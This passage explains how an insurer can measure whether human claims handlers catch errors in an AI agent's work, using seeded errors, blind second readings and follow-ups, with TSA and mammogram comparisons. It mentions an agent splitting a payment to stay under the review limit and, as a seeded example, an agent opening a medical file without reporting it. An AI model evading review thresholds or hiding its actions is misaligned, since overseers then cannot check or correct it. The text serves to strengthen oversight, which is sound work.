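Whether a claim gets reviewed also depends on what triggers the review. If the agent pays a $1,900 claim in two instalments of $950, neither payment reaches the review limit and no handler sees the claim.

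*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport baggage screeners. One system projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. TSA policy required airports to send in the results every month, but nearly 14% of airports sent none in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had new X-ray machines with incompatible software, and testing on those machines was off for an extended period. TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its results.

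Even a complete record of approvals would show only that handlers released the claims. To find out whether handlers catch errors, the insurer has to deliberately put some in what they review.

### A test with 40 seeded errors

A seeded error is a known problem placed among real cases. The insurer can make one by removing the exclusion check from a genuine run, or by changing an invoice date and everything that depends on it. A second expert should confirm that the error is real and that a reader could find it in the record. Evans and colleagues used only cancers that were visible on the image, including some that earlier readers had overlooked.

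Seeded runs must never pay real money or reach real customers. In the mammogram study, radiologists did not learn that a case had been inserted unless they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, and the researchers kept the inserted cases out of the hospital's official readings. The insurer could similarly let the handler press "release" and have the system quietly discard the payment.

If 20 of the insurer's 1,000 monthly claims are bad, ten seeded errors a month raise the share of bad runs from 2% to about 3%. After four months, the handlers have read 40 seeded runs:

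| Difficulty | Example | Seeded | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The agent ignores the deductible | 14 | 13 | 93% | 69% to 99% |
| Medium | The agent pays without checking the exclusions | 14 | 10 | 71% | 45% to 88% |
| Hard | The agent opens a medical file at step 60 and never mentions it | 12 | 5 | 42% | 19% to 68% |
| **All** | | **40** | **28** | **70%** | **55% to 82%** |

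The intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for shares in small samples. With *p* as the share caught, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 28 out of 40, this gives (0.748 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or 0.55 to 0.82. The insurer can be fairly sure that its handlers miss more than a sixth of errors like these, but can't tell whether they miss a fifth or two-fifths.

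The overall figure also depends on the mix of difficulties the insurer chose. If 60% of the agent's real errors are hard, 20% medium and 20% easy, the same handlers would catch about 58% of them. The insurer can estimate the real mix from errors it has found in other ways, though these will include too few of the hardest ones.

Forty seeded errors are too few to measure most improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 70% to 80%, the insurer would need about 290 before the change and another 290 after it.

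The test should include known good runs too, as the mammogram study did, because a handler who rejected every run would catch all 40 errors. The handler should also have to name each fault. If she rejects the run with the missing exclusion check because the invoice has no date, the payment stops, but she hasn't found the seeded error.

### Checks on real cases

In a **blind second reading**, another handler reviews the same runs without knowing the first handler's verdicts. Suppose the first handler finds 20 bad runs in a month's claims and the second finds 18, with 12 in common. The first handler caught 12 of the second's 18, which suggests a recall of 67%. That estimate is probably too high, because both handlers are likely to miss the same hard cases. Rereading the whole month also takes another 250 hours, while reading 40 seeded runs takes ten, plus the time to make them. The insurer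 could have second readers review only a sample and look mainly for kinds of error that nobody has thought to seed.

**Time per case** can reveal reviews that were too quick to be thorough. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes for a run of 10,000 words, so a handler who passes it after one minute has not read it all. She may still have checked the few steps that matter, and a long review time may only mean that she left the run open while she was away. The insurer can learn more by comparing how long handlers spent on runs where they caught a seeded error with how long they spent on runs where they missed one. If they spent much less time on the runs with missed errors, giving them more time might help.

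A low **rejection rate** is as ambiguous as Claude Code's 97%, but a sudden change in it is worth investigating. The insurer should also record the **reversal rate**, which is how often somebody overturns a handler's decision, and separate overturned rejections from overturned approvals. If a manager releases nine of every ten claims that handlers reject, the handlers may be too strict, or the manager may be discouraging them from rejecting claims they should reject. A second expert can usually tell which by reading a sample of those claims.

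Finally, the insurer can **follow up claims it has released**. Six months later, it picks some at random, phones the repair firms and checks what it owed. This can uncover a forged invoice that every handler would have passed because nothing in the run showed it was forged. To catch such an invoice, handlers need better information, such as from a call to the repair firm before payment, because reading the run more closely would not help.

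### Unrealistic seeds, and reviewers who recognise them

Invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, or odd in ways that no agent would produce, so real failures from past runs make the best seeds. TSA uses its results to adjust the airport images. It may replace an image that screeners almost always find with a harder one, and reassess one that they often miss in case it is unrealistically difficult. The insurer could do the same, but it should keep some seeds unchanged. Otherwise, a change in the score might come from the new seeds rather than the handlers.

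Reviewers may also learn to recognise a test. In another TSA programme, people carried forbidden items through checkpoints to see whether screeners would stop them. The testers were supposed to be strangers to the screeners, but officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding such people. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the earlier tests by local staff. TSA officials suspected the local tests had not stayed secret.

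Claims handlers might recognize the seeded test cases if the invented customers have no earlier claims. The insurer can tell handlers that the review includes test cases and later ask them to guess which cases were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the measured recall is probably too high.

Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding known targets with feedback helped them find more of the ordinary Ts. When the students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the added targets. If the insurer seeds mostly missing exclusion checks, its handlers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing a medical file. Recall measured on the seeded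 errors would then rise faster than recall on real ones.

That improvement would still be welcome, since many other remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list examples such as making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. But the experiment added 50 trials with targets to 250 trials, 25 of which already had one, so a quarter of all trials had a target. Ten seeded errors among 1,000 claims are unlikely to have much effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. The insurer should use seeded errors mainly to measure its review process and not count on them to improve it.

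### When measurement becomes punishment

TSA requires screeners who fail its covert tests to take extra training before they return to work, and it requires the same training of screeners who score too low on the projected images. Screeners told TSA that parts of a separate annual test caused needless anxiety and affected their performance. In 2015 the agency began to allow up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at practical skills.

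A handler who fears the result may refer every doubtful claim to a colleague, or spend her time trying to work out which errors were seeded. Individual scores are also unreliable. If five handlers share the 40 seeded errors, each reads eight. A handler who catches 70% of errors on average has about a one in five chance of catching four or fewer of her eight. Among five handlers of this ability, the chance that at least one scores that low is about two in three, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would often be punishing someone who was only unlucky.

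The insurer should therefore report recall for the whole team and keep individual results out of pay and appraisals. When a handler misses a seeded error, she and a colleague can open the run and look for the step that contained the evidence. If she never reached that step because the interface had collapsed it, or because she had only seven minutes for the claim, more training won't help her catch the next error.
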